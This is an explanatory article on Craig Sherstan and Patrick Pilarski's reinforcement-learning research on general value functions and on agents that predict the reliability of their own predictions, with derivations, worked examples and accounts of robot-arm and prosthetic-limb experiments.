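# Craig Sherstan and Patrick Pilarski on introspective agents and general value functions

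## General value functions and the research programme behind them

Craig Sherstan and Patrick Pilarski are artificial intelligence researchers who worked together at the University of Alberta on learning machines that hold their knowledge as predictions. Each prediction, called a general value function (GVF), is about something the machine can measure for itself, such as the current in a motor or the angle of a joint. In 2016, Sherstan and Pilarski proposed with Adam White and Marlos Machado that such a machine should also predict how good its own predictions are. By 2020, the two and other colleagues had built Γ-nets (Gamma-nets), estimators that can predict over many timescales. Their long-term aim was a prosthetic arm that learns from the person wearing it. The main open question about the work is whether estimating the reliability of its own predictions would make such an arm more helpful.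 The answer depends partly on what a GVF is and how an agent learns one.

### The researchers and the prosthetic arm

Pilarski came to the subject from electrical engineering. According to his University of Alberta staff page, *Patrick Pilarski, PhD, BASc, ICD.D*, he earned his doctorate at Alberta in 2009 and then did postdoctoral research under Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. He is now a professor in the university's Division of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation and co-leads the Bionic Limbs for Improved Natural Control laboratory. In 2017 he co-founded the Edmonton office of the AI company DeepMind, and he helped lead it until 2023.

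Sherstan had a career in software development before he returned to university to study AI (Sony AI, *Meet the Team #5*, 2022). Pilarski's personal website, *Patrick M. Pilarski*, lists him twice among Pilarski's graduates, for a master's degree in 2015 and a doctorate in 2020. For most of their joint papers, Sherstan ran the experiments and did most of the writing, and Pilarski supervised. Sherstan now works at Sony AI, whose profile of him, *Craig Sherstan*, describes his field as reinforcement learning for video games, including the racing game Gran Turismo. He gives his base as Tokyo on Bluesky (Sherstan, 2025).

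A practical problem with powered artificial arms motivated the research. In his master's thesis, *Towards Prosthetic Arms as Wearable Intelligent Robots*, Sherstan (2015) wrote that the core problem was that modern arms offer more functions than an amputee can attend to at once. In a common arrangement, the wearer moves one joint at a time using muscle contractions detected by electrodes on the residual limb, and must send an extra signal to switch joints. Sherstan hypothesised that an arm that learned from experience and pursued its own goals could compensate for this limited communication between person and device.

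Sherstan's doctoral dissertation, *Representation and General Value Functions* (2020), set a wider goal of building robots capable of continual learning, meaning that they keep adding knowledge and skills from their own experience with no final task in view. The specific case he had in mind was still prosthetic limbs that adapt to their user and surroundings. This case strictly limits the choice of method, because a limb has to learn while somebody is using it, on modest hardware, and without an engineer to label its data.

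### From reward to general value functions

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn to behave from a numerical signal called reward. At each discrete timestep, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a reward and enters a new state. In a race, for instance, the reward might be −1 on every timestep until the finish, so the fastest run earns the highest total.

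A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Most methods give distant rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count for more as γ approaches 1.

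A robot never observes the full state of the world. It makes predictions and chooses actions using a state representation, a set of features derived mostly from its sensors.

A general value function (GVF) keeps this machinery, but the predicted quantity need not be reward. Its three parts are a policy, a cumulant and a timescale. The cumulant is the signal whose future sum the GVF predicts. In Sherstan's example, a mobile robot predicts how much current its motors will draw over the next three seconds if it drives forward. The policy is to drive forward, the cumulant is motor current, and the timescale is three seconds. High current need not be good or bad for the robot. With suitable algorithms, the robot can learn this prediction from brief periods of forward driving that occur while it follows another policy.

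GVFs took this form in Horde, a learning architecture that Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, including Pilarski, tested on a sensor-covered mobile robot called the Critterbot (2011). Horde consists of many small independent learners, called demons, each responsible for one GVF and all learning in parallel from the same stream of experience. In one test, a demon learned to predict how many timesteps remained before the robot reached an obstacle. In another, a demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and it adjusted its predictions when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet, suspended it in mid-air and then placed it on a wooden floor. Sutton and colleagues wrote that they had made only suggestive comments about how a robot might use such knowledge.

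Later work found uses for the predictions. The simplest was to trigger a fixed reaction. Joseph Modayil and Sutton had a robot cut its motors whenever the predicted chance of a stalled wheel passed a threshold. Sherstan was mainly interested in feeding the predictions back into the agent's state representation. Two places in a building may look identical to a robot's sensors but lead to different futures, and including predictions among the robot's features gives it a way to tell them apart.

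### Learning from the temporal-difference error

The quantity that a GVF estimates is the return, the discounted sum of the cumulants that actually follow. If C₁ is the next reading of the signal, C₂ the one after it, and so on, the return is

G = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …

The GVF is the expected value of G, given the present state and the policy. An agent could learn it by waiting for all the readings to come in and then correcting its estimate, but the wait is long when γ is high. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait by means of a simple rearrangement. Everything after the first term of G is γ times the return from the next state, so the estimate V(S) for the present state S should on average equal the next reading C plus γ times the estimate V(S′) for the next state S′. The shortfall is the TD error:

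δ = C + γV(S′) − V(S)

The agent then moves its estimate a small part of the way, set by a step size α:

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

Suppose the robot has been driving over a smooth floor, where its motors draw a steady 2 amps, and γ is 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the correct prediction is 20. The robot then rolls onto carpet and the next reading is 3 amps, while the estimates for the present and next states are both still 20. The TD error is 3 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 1, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate for the present state rises from 20 to 20.1. If the robot stays on the carpet, repeated updates move the estimates towards 30, the discounted sum of a steady 3 amps, where the error is 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0.

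A TD error is an imperfect measure of how wrong a prediction is. In the same example, the robot's estimate was 10 too low when it first reached the carpet, yet the TD error was only 1. The error compares one prediction with a slightly later prediction plus a new reading. If both predictions are off by the same amount, most of the mistake cancels, and more of it cancels at longer timescales.

An agent with only a few states can keep a table with one estimate for each, but real sensors produce too many combinations of readings for that. The robots in these experiments computed each prediction as a weighted sum of features and used TD learning to adjust the weights, so what they learned in one situation carried over to others with similar features.

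### Timescale

The discount factor is awkward to interpret by itself, but it converts into a number of timesteps. Sutton and colleagues suggested reading 1 − γ as the chance that the prediction terminates at each step, which makes γ the chance that it continues. Let τ be the expected number of steps before termination. The first step always counts. With probability γ there is another, and from that point the expected remaining length is τ again. So τ = 1 + γτ, which gives

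τ = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the prediction covers about the next 10 timesteps, and with γ = 0.967, about the next 30. Thirty timesteps take about one second if the agent updates 30 times a second. At 10 updates a second, they take three seconds, which is the horizon in the motor-current example.

"Three seconds" is approximate, though, because discounting still gives some weight to timesteps beyond τ. For γ = 0.967, the first 30 timesteps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight, and all later timesteps share the rest. The size of a prediction also grows with its timescale. A steady 2 amps gives a prediction of 20 when τ is 10 and about 60 when τ is 30, so anyone comparing predictions across timescales has to divide by τ first.

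γ can also vary over time. For a robot that predicts how many timesteps will pass before its bump sensor fires, Sherstan uses a cumulant of 1 on every timestep and a γ of, say, 0.99 that drops to 0 at the bump. Discounting makes the prediction lower than the actual number of timesteps, and the gap grows with distance, so a wall 70 steps away gives a prediction of about 50. The obstacle demon in Horde had γ = 1 until its proximity sensor crossed a threshold, so it predicted the actual number of timesteps.

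*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes how the Critterbot robot learned predictions at several timescales at once. The word "nexting" comes from psychology, where it refers to people's continual small predictions about what is about to happen to them. The robot updated its predictions ten times a second, so γ values of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 gave timescales of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. It predicted 53 sensor readings and 487 of its internal features at each timescale, making 2,160 predictions. A laptop updated them all in 55 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle. As the robot followed the walls of its pen past a lamp, its eight-second prediction for a light sensor rose before the light did and fell before the light faded. Most of the learning took place in the first half hour. Pilarski joined the follow-up, *Acquiring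 a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012), which again reported thousands of accurate predictions at ten updates a second.

### Checking a prediction against experience

A GVF can learn without human labels because the agent's own sensors supply the correct answers, whereas a program that learns to name the objects in photographs usually needs people to supply the names. For example, a robot predicts its motor current, drives forward, reads the current and corrects itself. In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) compared this to the way scientific knowledge develops through prediction, procedure and observation. People still chose which questions the Alberta robots would learn to answer.

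Such checks still take time away from learning. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) had a robot learn 795 predictions about five simple policies, such as driving forward or rotating clockwise, while it moved around its pen mostly at random. To test the predictions, they interrupted the robot every few seconds and had it follow one of the five policies for five seconds, then compared the prediction made at the start with the return that followed. The predictions accounted for a substantial part of the variation in the returns, but the tests took up half of the run, which lasted more than seven hours, and learning stopped during each test. An agent with thousands of policies to learn about, or with predictions that reach minutes ahead, could not test itself this way. White and colleagues therefore developed running estimates of learning progress that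 the robot could compute from its ordinary updates.

A GVF estimates an expected value, which may not be an outcome that can occur. Sherstan gives the example of an agent at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to position −1 and the right door to position +1, and the agent takes them on alternate days. A simple GVF for the agent's position will settle on 0, which is the correct average even though the agent never ends up there. A single outcome of +1 therefore does not refute the prediction, and the agent can judge it only over many visits.

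In this example, the agent could predict today's door exactly if its state representation included yesterday's choice. If it chose by tossing a fair coin, no feature available beforehand would help, and 0 would remain the best estimate. An agent that always stopped at the midpoint would also predict 0, and would always be right. The GVF outputs 0 in the original example and in both of these variations, with no indication of how far to trust it. This gap led Sherstan and his colleagues to propose that agents should also predict their own errors.

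## The argument that an agent should predict its own reliability

In their four-page 2016 position paper, Sherstan and colleagues started from the fact that a GVF does not indicate how reliable its predictions are. The agent already has relevant signals, because every TD update produces an error and changes some weights, and the agent can keep statistics on where it has been. They proposed using these internal signals as cumulants, so that an agent would learn to predict its own errors in the same way it learns to predict motor current.

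They wanted a method that learns during operation, one step at a time, and whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of features. A GVF learned by TD methods already meets these requirements, which was much of its appeal, though they allowed that confidence intervals or ensembles of many predictors might also be suitable. If a prediction is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, each update adjusts up to 1,000 weights, and a second GVF that predicts the first one's error requires about as much computation again. This is a small amount for one prediction, but the total grows with the number of predictions. With one GVF for error and another for variance, the Critterbot's 2,160 predictions would become 6,480.

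Using a single format also means that a prediction about reliability can be used like any other prediction, for example as a feature in the agent's state representation or as the cumulant of another GVF.

### Certainty, confidence and five conjectures

Sherstan expanded the argument in his dissertation and changed its vocabulary. The 2016 paper used the term "confidence measures", but the dissertation uses a distinction between certainty and confidence that Alexandre Pouget and colleagues had drawn in neuroscience. Certainty applies to a prediction, and is high when the range of likely outcomes is narrow. Confidence is the agent's estimate of the probability that its choice is right. If a prosthetic arm predicts that its wearer wants the wrist to turn clockwise by between 20 and 80 degrees, its certainty about the angle is low, but it can still be highly confident in starting to turn clockwise.

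An agent seldom knows the full distribution of outcomes, so Sherstan suggested that simpler signals could stand in for it. He called these certainty measures. They are one kind of introspective signal, a signal about the agent's own learning or experience. He then made five conjectures:

1. Including introspective signals improves an agent's state representation.
2. Including predictions of those signals improves it further.
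3. Certainty measures help an agent to estimate its confidence.
4. They allow it to decide when and how to use a prediction.
5. Several certainty measures improve its decisions and learning more than one does.

Sherstan acknowledged that introspective measures were not new. Many researchers had used them as exploration bonuses, for example by giving an agent extra reward for entering states it had rarely visited. Others had used them in hand-written rules. For example, Shreyansh Daftry and colleagues had a drone predict how often its own collision forecasts would be wrong and start a safety procedure when that figure passed a threshold. The new step, according to Sherstan, was to make the measures part of the state representation, from which the agent learns its behaviour. He reported finding no earlier work that did so.

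He argues for the change partly on the basis of timing. An agent receives an exploration bonus only after it has entered the rare state, so it learns to return to places that used to be unfamiliar. If its features included visit counts, it might learn to seek out places because they are unfamiliar. A bonus also always encourages exploration, whereas the right response to unfamiliarity depends on the setting. The agent may do well to explore an unfamiliar room that is safe, but it should slow down near a staircase. An agent that has the measure among its features could in principle learn both responses.

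The agent would need experience to learn them, though, and every added feature gives it more to learn. Sherstan himself says a good state representation should contain everything the agent needs and nothing extra to confuse it. By that standard, a certainty measure should be included only if the agent needs it for the task, so the first two conjectures are empirical claims.

### Counting visits

The simplest of the three measures in the 2016 paper tracks how often the agent has visited a state. It is a GVF with a cumulant of 1 and γ = 0, so its TD error is 1 − V(S). If the values are stored in a table and start at zero, with a step size of 0.1, each visit moves V(S) a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. V(S) is 0.1 after one visit, 0.65 after 10 and 0.88 after 20.

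The correct answer to this predictive question is 1 in every state, so the agent's estimate is informative only while the agent is still learning it. After 50 visits the estimate exceeds 0.99 and barely distinguishes 50 visits from 5,000. With a smaller step size, it rises more slowly and can distinguish higher visit counts. The estimate for a state also doesn't change while the agent is elsewhere, even if the surroundings do. Sherstan therefore listed the time since the last visit as a separate candidate measure.

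Robots that learn from features have a further difficulty, because the GVF counts features instead of states. A feature that is always active is counted in every situation, so even a completely new one will look partly familiar. Sherstan called his method naive for this reason and noted that counting visits properly with approximate features was still an open problem.

### Predicting the squared error

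A low visit count is only indirect evidence that a prediction is poor. A GVF whose cumulant comes from that prediction's TD error, again with γ = 0, measures this more directly. In the main text of the 2016 paper, the proposed cumulant is the TD error itself, and only a figure caption specifies its square. The error has to be squared because TD learning adjusts an estimate until its errors average zero. Once learning in a table has settled, a prediction of the signed error is therefore 0 in every state, however large the individual errors are.

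In the two-door example, the agent predicts a position of 0 and ends up at −1 or +1. Its errors average 0, but their squares average 1. For the agent that always stops at the midpoint, the squares average 0, so the squared-error GVF distinguishes the reliable prediction of 0 from the unreliable one.

This measure cannot distinguish the agent that alternates between the doors from the agent that tosses a coin. Both get a reading of 1, although only the first agent's error is avoidable. A high reading can also mean that the agent has had too little practice. The visit count helps identify inexperience, which may well explain a large error after very few visits. If the error is still large after hundreds of visits, that points to noise or a missing feature. The main reason for wanting several measures is to tell these causes apart, which Sherstan and colleagues illustrated with a simulated robot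 in a small grid world.

Tying the error to the state can also warn the agent earlier than a running average of recent errors, which rises only after predictions have started to fail. A squared-error GVF can estimate the error for a state before the agent re-enters it, which leaves time to slow down or choose another route. If the GVF's estimates start high, regions the agent has never visited will count as unreliable until experience lowers those estimates.

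### The variance of the return

With γ = 0, the squared-error GVF covers only one timestep. A prediction that reaches several seconds ahead can go wrong at any point in that period, and the variance of the return covers the whole period. In 2016 Sherstan and colleagues suggested calculating this variance from the difference between two GVFs. *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance of the Return* (2018) presented a more direct method. Sherstan led that work and ran most of the experiments. Kenny Young and Richard Sutton had posed the algorithm, and the other authors were Dylan Ashley, Brendan Bennett, Adam White and Martha White. Pilarski was not an author. The paper also credits Sato and colleagues, who had used the simplest version of the method in 2001.

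The derivation takes a few lines. Let V be the correct prediction, G the return from state S, and G′ the return from the next state S′. Since G = C + γG′, the gap between the return and its prediction is

G − V(S) = δ + γ(G′ − V(S′))

Squaring both sides gives

(G − V(S))² = δ² + γ²(G′ − V(S′))² + 2γδ(G′ − V(S′))

Now average over everything that can happen from a given state s. The left side becomes the variance of the return, v(s). The last term on the right disappears. By the time the agent reaches S′, the error δ has already taken its value, and the return from S′ is on average equal to V(S′), so the bracket averages zero. The middle term becomes γ² times the variance from the next state. Writing E for the average,

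v(s) = E[δ² + γ²v(S′)]

The variance has the form of a GVF with δ² as its cumulant and γ² as its discount, so an agent can learn it by ordinary TD learning. One GVF predicts the signal, and a second predicts the discounted sum of the first one's squared errors. The second GVF has a shorter timescale. If γ = 0.9, its discount is 0.81, so it covers about 5 timesteps instead of 10.

In a chain of four steps with no discounting, where each step gives a random reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the correct predictions from the four states are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The TD error on every step is the reward minus 1, so its square averages 1. The variance of the return is 1 from the last state, and each earlier state adds 1, so the variances from the four states are also 4, 3, 2 and 1.

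A prediction can be correct even when the variance is high. For the agent that tosses a coin, the correct expected value is 0 and the variance is 1. Sherstan thought the measure would be most useful for choosing between ways of behaving. He imagined two driving policies with the same expected return, one sedate and one fast but with occasional accidents. An agent that compares only expected returns has no reason to prefer either, but if it also predicts variance, it can pick the safer one.

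### How the direct method performed

The 2018 experiments compared this method with one that Martha White and Adam White had published in 2016. The older method learns the average return and the average squared return, or second moment, then subtracts the square of the average return from the second moment.

*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the work, shows when the subtraction causes trouble. On the four-step chain, with all estimates starting at zero and all step sizes equal, the two methods behaved alike. When the value estimate had a step size of 0.01 and the other estimates 0.001, the second-moment method's variance estimate fell well below zero, which is impossible for a real variance, before it recovered. The direct method's estimate rose smoothly to the correct level.

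From the first state of the chain, the average return is 4 and the average squared return is 20, so the variance is 20 − 16 = 4. If the estimate of the return has reached 4 while the slower estimate of the squared return has only reached 5, the second-moment method gives a variance of 5 − 16 = −11. (The experiment used a return that mixes in the agent's own value estimates, so its true variances were somewhat lower, but the mechanism is the same.) The direct method cannot go negative in a table that starts at zero, because it only averages squares. When the estimate of the return was the slower one, both methods overshot the true variance, and the second-moment method overshot it further.

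Unequal step sizes can arise in practice because algorithms that tune them automatically may choose a different one for each estimator. When one such algorithm, ADADELTA, set the step sizes, the second-moment estimates were again more scattered. Sherstan attributed the scatter to larger updates, since squared returns are larger than squared deviations from the average. He expected the difference to grow in tasks such as hovering a helicopter, where a crash might carry a reward of minus one million.

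The test closest to a robot's conditions used a few features instead of a table. The task was a random walk over 30 states, adapted from Aviv Tamar and colleagues' *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (2016). At each step the agent moves towards the exit with probability 0.7 or away from it with probability 0.3, and receives a reward of −1. The variance estimators used only a constant, the position and its square. Sherstan gave both methods the step size that suited the second-moment method best. After 3 million timesteps, averaged over 100 runs, the direct method's estimates almost exactly matched the true variance, while the second-moment method's were visibly off and varied more between runs.

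The direct method was more biased when the value estimates were wrong. In a randomly generated task with five states, Sherstan added random errors to the correct values and kept them fixed. Averaged over 120 runs, the second-moment method came closer to the true variance, but its individual estimates were far more scattered. The direct method tended to overestimate the variance, because errors in the values enter the TD errors and squaring stops them from cancelling. Sherstan judged the direct method less affected overall, based on mean squared error, which counts both bias and scatter. That seems the right criterion for a prosthetic arm, which has only one run to learn from.

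Sherstan and colleagues had proved a limit on this kind of damage for the table case. If the squared error in the values and a term for accumulated later errors both stay below ε, the variance estimate is off by at most 3ε. *Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods* (Bennett, 2021), a master's thesis supervised by Sutton, extended the theory. It showed that the method always estimates the discounted sum of future squared TD errors, which equals the variance when the value estimates are correct. It also showed that the method converges to a single answer when the estimates are weighted sums of features. An agent judging its own reliability may even benefit from an estimate that rises when its values are wrong, although that estimate no longer measures variance alone.

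### Accurate predictions that do not help

All of this assumes that a prediction the agent can trust is worth having. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski later challenged that assumption in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* (2023), arguing that a prediction can score well on accuracy and still be useless for the agent's purpose.

They began with a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One estimator repeats the last value it observed. Another estimator's output rises before the signal rises and falls before it falls, but does not match the true return exactly. The first has the lower error over the period they plotted, but it never anticipates a change. If the signal represented a collision, the first estimator's output would rise only after the collision had happened.

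Kearney and colleagues then set up an example in Minecraft, where an agent moved around a walled pen and predicted whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One GVF made the prediction from features of 100 randomly chosen pixels. Another had a single feature that was always on, so it could do little more than follow the most recent touches. They scored both with RUPEE, a running measure of how close a GVF is to the best estimate its features allow. The GVF with one feature accumulated less error on this measure over 250,000 timesteps, presumably because its best possible estimate was so poor that it reached it quickly.

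The harm appeared in two further GVFs, which used the touch prediction as their cumulant to predict whether the agent would touch a wall after turning left or right. They failed when built on the one-feature version. For instance, as the agent turned away from a wall, its prediction of whether there was a wall on its left was wrong. Their RUPEE scores were only slightly worse than those of the working versions, so this error measure barely reflected the failure.

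The 2016 certainty measures would probably not have detected it either if they had used the same single feature. With one feature that is always on, a visit count is soon close to 1 everywhere, and a squared-error GVF can learn only one average for the whole pen. Giving these measures richer features than the prediction they judge would help reveal where it fails, but would take some extra computation.

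The conjecture about several measures is a partial reply, since it never made accuracy the only test of a prediction. Kearney and colleagues propose a similar remedy, and they cite the 2016 paper as an earlier suggestion of it. They let the agent learn a separate step size for each feature, then divided the size of each feature's weight by its step size. A large result indicates that the feature matters to the prediction and that its weight has settled. This quantity distinguished the useful touch prediction from the useless one, which the step sizes alone had not done. It is an introspective signal that Sherstan's list of candidates did not include.

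Their remedy is still to judge a prediction by its features, but its usefulness depends on what the agent is trying to do. Sherstan's first two conjectures suggest a way to connect the two. If the state representation includes the predictions and their certainty measures, an agent learning from reward can learn which of them to act on. Kearney and colleagues did not test this in their Minecraft experiments, because they judged the touch predictions by how well those supported further predictions, not by any reward the agent earned.

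## Demonstrations on robots and on arms driven by people

Between 2016 and 2018, Sherstan, Pilarski and colleagues tested the certainty measures in a small simulation and then on two robot arms. Each time, they plotted the measures to see whether high readings corresponded to less trustworthy predictions. The learning systems did not act on the readings, so these demonstrations cannot show that the measures improve decisions. In separate trials, Pilarski's group had people work with machines that learned predictions, but those machines did not indicate how reliable their predictions were.

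### A robot that predicts the colour of walls

The simulated robot that Sherstan and colleagues described in 2016 moves around a three-by-three grid. In every cell, it predicts the hue it would see in each of four directions if it kept going that way until it hit a wall. Hue is a number from 0 to 360, and the robot can read it only by bumping into the wall. Each prediction is a GVF with γ = 1 until the bump and γ = 0 at the bump. Its cumulant is 0 until the bump and then equals the hue, so the correct prediction is the average hue the robot would find there. The top wall changes colour a great deal from one timestep to the next, and the other walls change little or not at all. The robot moves at random, but more often up and left.

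For each prediction, the robot keeps a visit count that starts at zero and an estimate of squared error that starts high. In the upper-left corner it has bumped into both walls many times, so the visit counts are high for both, but the estimated error is low for the left wall and high for the top one. A robot that relied on visit counts alone would trust its prediction for the top wall when it should not.

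The error estimate alone would have kept the robot from trusting that prediction, but it is also high in the lower-right cells, where the robot has hardly been and the estimates are still close to their starting level. The visit count distinguishes the two cases. More practice would improve the predictions in the lower right but would not make the top wall predictable.

The error estimate should also miss some poor predictions, because it covers only one timestep. When the robot moves up from the middle row, it enters another cell and reads no hue. The TD error is then the difference between two neighbouring estimates of the same average, which is small once both have settled, even though the hue the robot will eventually see is still unpredictable. The variance of the return would reflect that unpredictability, because it adds up the squared errors of all the steps to the wall. Sherstan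 and colleagues reported that predictions of variance gave a similar pattern to the error estimate, but they did not plot them, and a grid three cells deep leaves little room for a difference. They also gave the robot no task, so relying on a poor prediction would have had no consequences.

### A choice of path on the Bento Arm

The second demonstration comes from a 2017 conference abstract, *Confident Decision Making with General Value Functions*, and Sherstan describes it in his dissertation. A user moved the shoulder and elbow of a robot called the Bento Arm with a joystick, following a circuit of waypoints on a screen. Each lap began at the bottom and went up to a waypoint where the path split. The user always went left for about the first 4,200 timesteps (2 minutes 20 seconds at 30 updates a second) and could go either way after that.

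One GVF predicted the shoulder's position about a second ahead. Its features came from the angles of the two joints and fading traces of their recent values, so it had no information about which way the user would turn. During the left-only laps, it learned to predict the left turn. Once the user began to choose, its prediction near the split moved towards the middle, leaning slightly towards the side the user had taken on the previous lap. As in the example of the two doors, the prediction was an average that fell between the two likely outcomes.

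A second GVF estimated the squared error of this prediction. Its output was fairly low during the left-only laps, but after the change it rose as the arm approached the split and stayed high near it. A third GVF, which used the second GVF's output as its cumulant, rose much earlier in the lap. Both gave some warning before the user turned.

The system also calculated unexpected demon error (UDE), a measure of surprise that Adam White and colleagues had introduced in 2014:

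UDE = |recent average TD error| / (standard deviation of all TD errors so far + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. If a prediction's errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their recent average is 2, UDE is about 4. When a signal is always noisy, its prediction errors vary widely and tend to cancel in the average, so UDE stays low. A run of unusually large errors in one direction raises it. On the Bento Arm, the latest error had a weight of 60 per cent in the recent average, so UDE reacted almost at once. It spiked when the user began to move left or right from the split, by which time it would have been too late to ask which way to go.

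The error after timestep 4,200 may have been high because the right-hand path was new or because the user's choice was unpredictable. The visit count again helps to separate these causes, since it was lower on the right-hand path than on the approach to the split, which the user had passed through on every lap. A high error in a familiar place suggests a real choice. Sherstan proposed combining the measures in this way, but he did not set a threshold for declaring a decision point. The demonstration therefore gives no rate of missed choices or false alarms, and the circuit had only one split, which the experimenters had put there.

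### Predicting surprise on the Modular Prosthetic Limb

In 2018, Johannes Günther, Alex Kearney, Michael Dawson, Sherstan and Pilarski had a system learn to predict its own surprise. They used the Modular Prosthetic Limb, an artificial arm with 17 powered degrees of freedom and sensors in its motors. The arm held a resting position for two minutes, and then an experimenter pushed it roughly once a minute. The recording of about 20 minutes contains 21 pushes and 5,217 timesteps.

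The arm transmits its readings in packets of 3,520 bits. The system learned to predict every bit one timestep ahead and calculated the UDE of each prediction. It then learned another 3,520 GVFs, each with one of these UDEs as its cumulant. The raw bits gave the researchers many kinds of signal at once. Some bits never changed, and some responded to the pushes. Others, including some in the load readings, flickered unpredictably, and the predictions for these settled around 0.5.

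UDE separated ordinary noise from the effects of a push fairly well. In one stretch that Sherstan examined closely, some velocity bits flickered throughout, but their UDE rose significantly only when the experimenter pushed the arm. The arm's sensor readings do not directly provide this information.

The predictions of UDE were less informative about time. They used γ = 0.999, a timescale of 1,000 timesteps, which covers about four pushes. After the first push, the predictions for the affected bits rose and stayed high. In the part of the recording Sherstan enlarged, two pushes were about 220 timesteps apart, so immediately after one push, the next counts for about 80 per cent of its full weight (0.999²²⁰ ≈ 0.80), and later pushes add to the total. If the pushes continued at this interval and all caused the same spike in UDE, the correct prediction would be only a fifth lower just after a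 push than just before it. Such a prediction shows which bits are often surprising, but is a poor guide to when the next surprise will come.

A shorter timescale would probably not have helped in this experiment, because a person pushed the arm and its readings at rest contained little or no sign that a push was coming. Sherstan acknowledged that the predictions of UDE were largely independent of the arm's state. He suggested that a robot able to predict the surprise that comes with damage might learn to avoid the damage. The robot would need a warning sign in its readings and an action that helps, and this experiment provided neither.

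### From measuring to deciding

The Bento Arm result suggests the most direct use in a prosthesis. If predicted error rises before a choice, the arm could ask the user which way to go. Sherstan proposed prompts of this kind. An arm that moves some joints by itself could also stop helping when its forecast is poor. If it forecasts strain on its motors, it could warn the user early when the forecast is reliable and otherwise wait for more evidence.

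Despite its title, the 2017 abstract did not test any of these. In the experiment, the user made every decision and the system only learned predictions. Sherstan described the benefit to decisions as speculation.

Other researchers had already used similar measures to change a robot's behaviour. Sherstan's review of earlier work includes Adam White's 2015 dissertation, in which surprise triggered a switch between policies, and a 2017 system by Gregory Kahn and colleagues that penalised fast movement when its predictions were uncertain. In both, the designers decided in advance how a high reading should affect behaviour, whereas Sherstan's conjectures concern an agent that learns how to respond.

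Researchers working on language-model agents now have a similar aim but use a different mechanism. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, estimated whether three small open models would succeed at tasks in a command shell, a database and Python. One of their methods averages a model's internal activations at the points where it commits to an action, reduces the average to 64 numbers, and feeds these to a simple classifier trained on earlier successes and failures. For the largest model on database tasks, the classifier scored a successful run higher than a failed one 84 per cent of the time. A score based on the model's output probabilities did so 62 per cent of the time. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, asked agents in the game Minecraft to state their confidence in words, and found that prompting them to reason step by step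 made the stated confidence more accurate. Both approaches estimate something close to confidence in Sherstan's sense, the chance that the agent's choices are right. The classifier needs runs that someone has marked as successes or failures, whereas a GVF for squared error learns during operation from errors the agent already computes. Mammen and colleagues suggest using their scores to decide when to intervene in a run, but they tested only how well the scores predicted success.

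### Sharing control and feeding back forecasts

In the earlier *Direct Predictive Collaborative Control of a Prosthetic Arm*, Sherstan, Modayil and Pilarski (2015) used GVFs to predict the user's behaviour and sent the predictions straight to the joints the user was not controlling, so that several joints moved together. They reported that this improved users' performance on coordinated movements and that the system could learn from ordinary use, without a special training environment.

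In this design, the predictions control the joints directly, and no separate estimate of their reliability adjusts how much the system helps. That could cause trouble at the Bento Arm's split. If the system controlled the shoulder there, the average of left and right would send it towards the middle, or slightly towards the side the user chose last time. With an error estimate, the system could leave the joint to the user when the estimated error was high. Sherstan had both the predictions and the error estimates by 2017, but the Bento Arm demonstration did not combine them.

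A machine can also give the user its forecast and let them control the movement. Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2019) tested this with five able-bodied people in *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb*. Each used a joystick to swing a robot arm from side to side inside a box, and tried to come close to the walls without hitting them hard. Blindfolds and music kept them from seeing the arm or hearing it tap the walls. In one five-minute task they had no feedback. In the next, a motor on their shoulder vibrated when the load on the arm's motor passed a threshold. In the last, it vibrated when a GVF's forecast of that load over roughly the next 0.6 seconds passed a threshold.

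The average load was significantly lower with the forecast than with either alternative. Feedback about the current load was not significantly better than none, presumably because the arm had already hit the wall by the time the user felt the vibration. However, every participant did the tasks in the same order, with the forecast last, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Participants could tell from the vibration only whether the forecast was above the threshold, not whether it was based on many collisions or few.

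Parker and colleagues stopped the learning after an initial training task to keep the comparison between kinds of feedback clear. They noted that if learning continued during use, the system would record low loads near the walls while the user avoided them, and would gradually stop predicting high loads there. An error-based measure such as a squared-error GVF would not detect this at first, because the forecast of low load would keep coming true, even though it would be wrong for a user who received no warnings. Parker and colleagues proposed using off-policy learning, which lets an agent predict the results of one way of behaving while it follows another.

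### Explaining predictions to a partner

In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022) later treated feedback of this kind as a form of explanation. They point out that a GVF's policy, cumulant and timescale specify what its prediction is about. It is harder to explain why the prediction has a particular value, unless that value is a weighted sum of inputs that a person can interpret. They argue that an agent must first "explain" a decision to itself by judging whether a prediction is reliable enough to act on, and they recommend using internal signals such as variance and UDE for this. The agent can then show others its reasons through its actions or by displaying its predictions.

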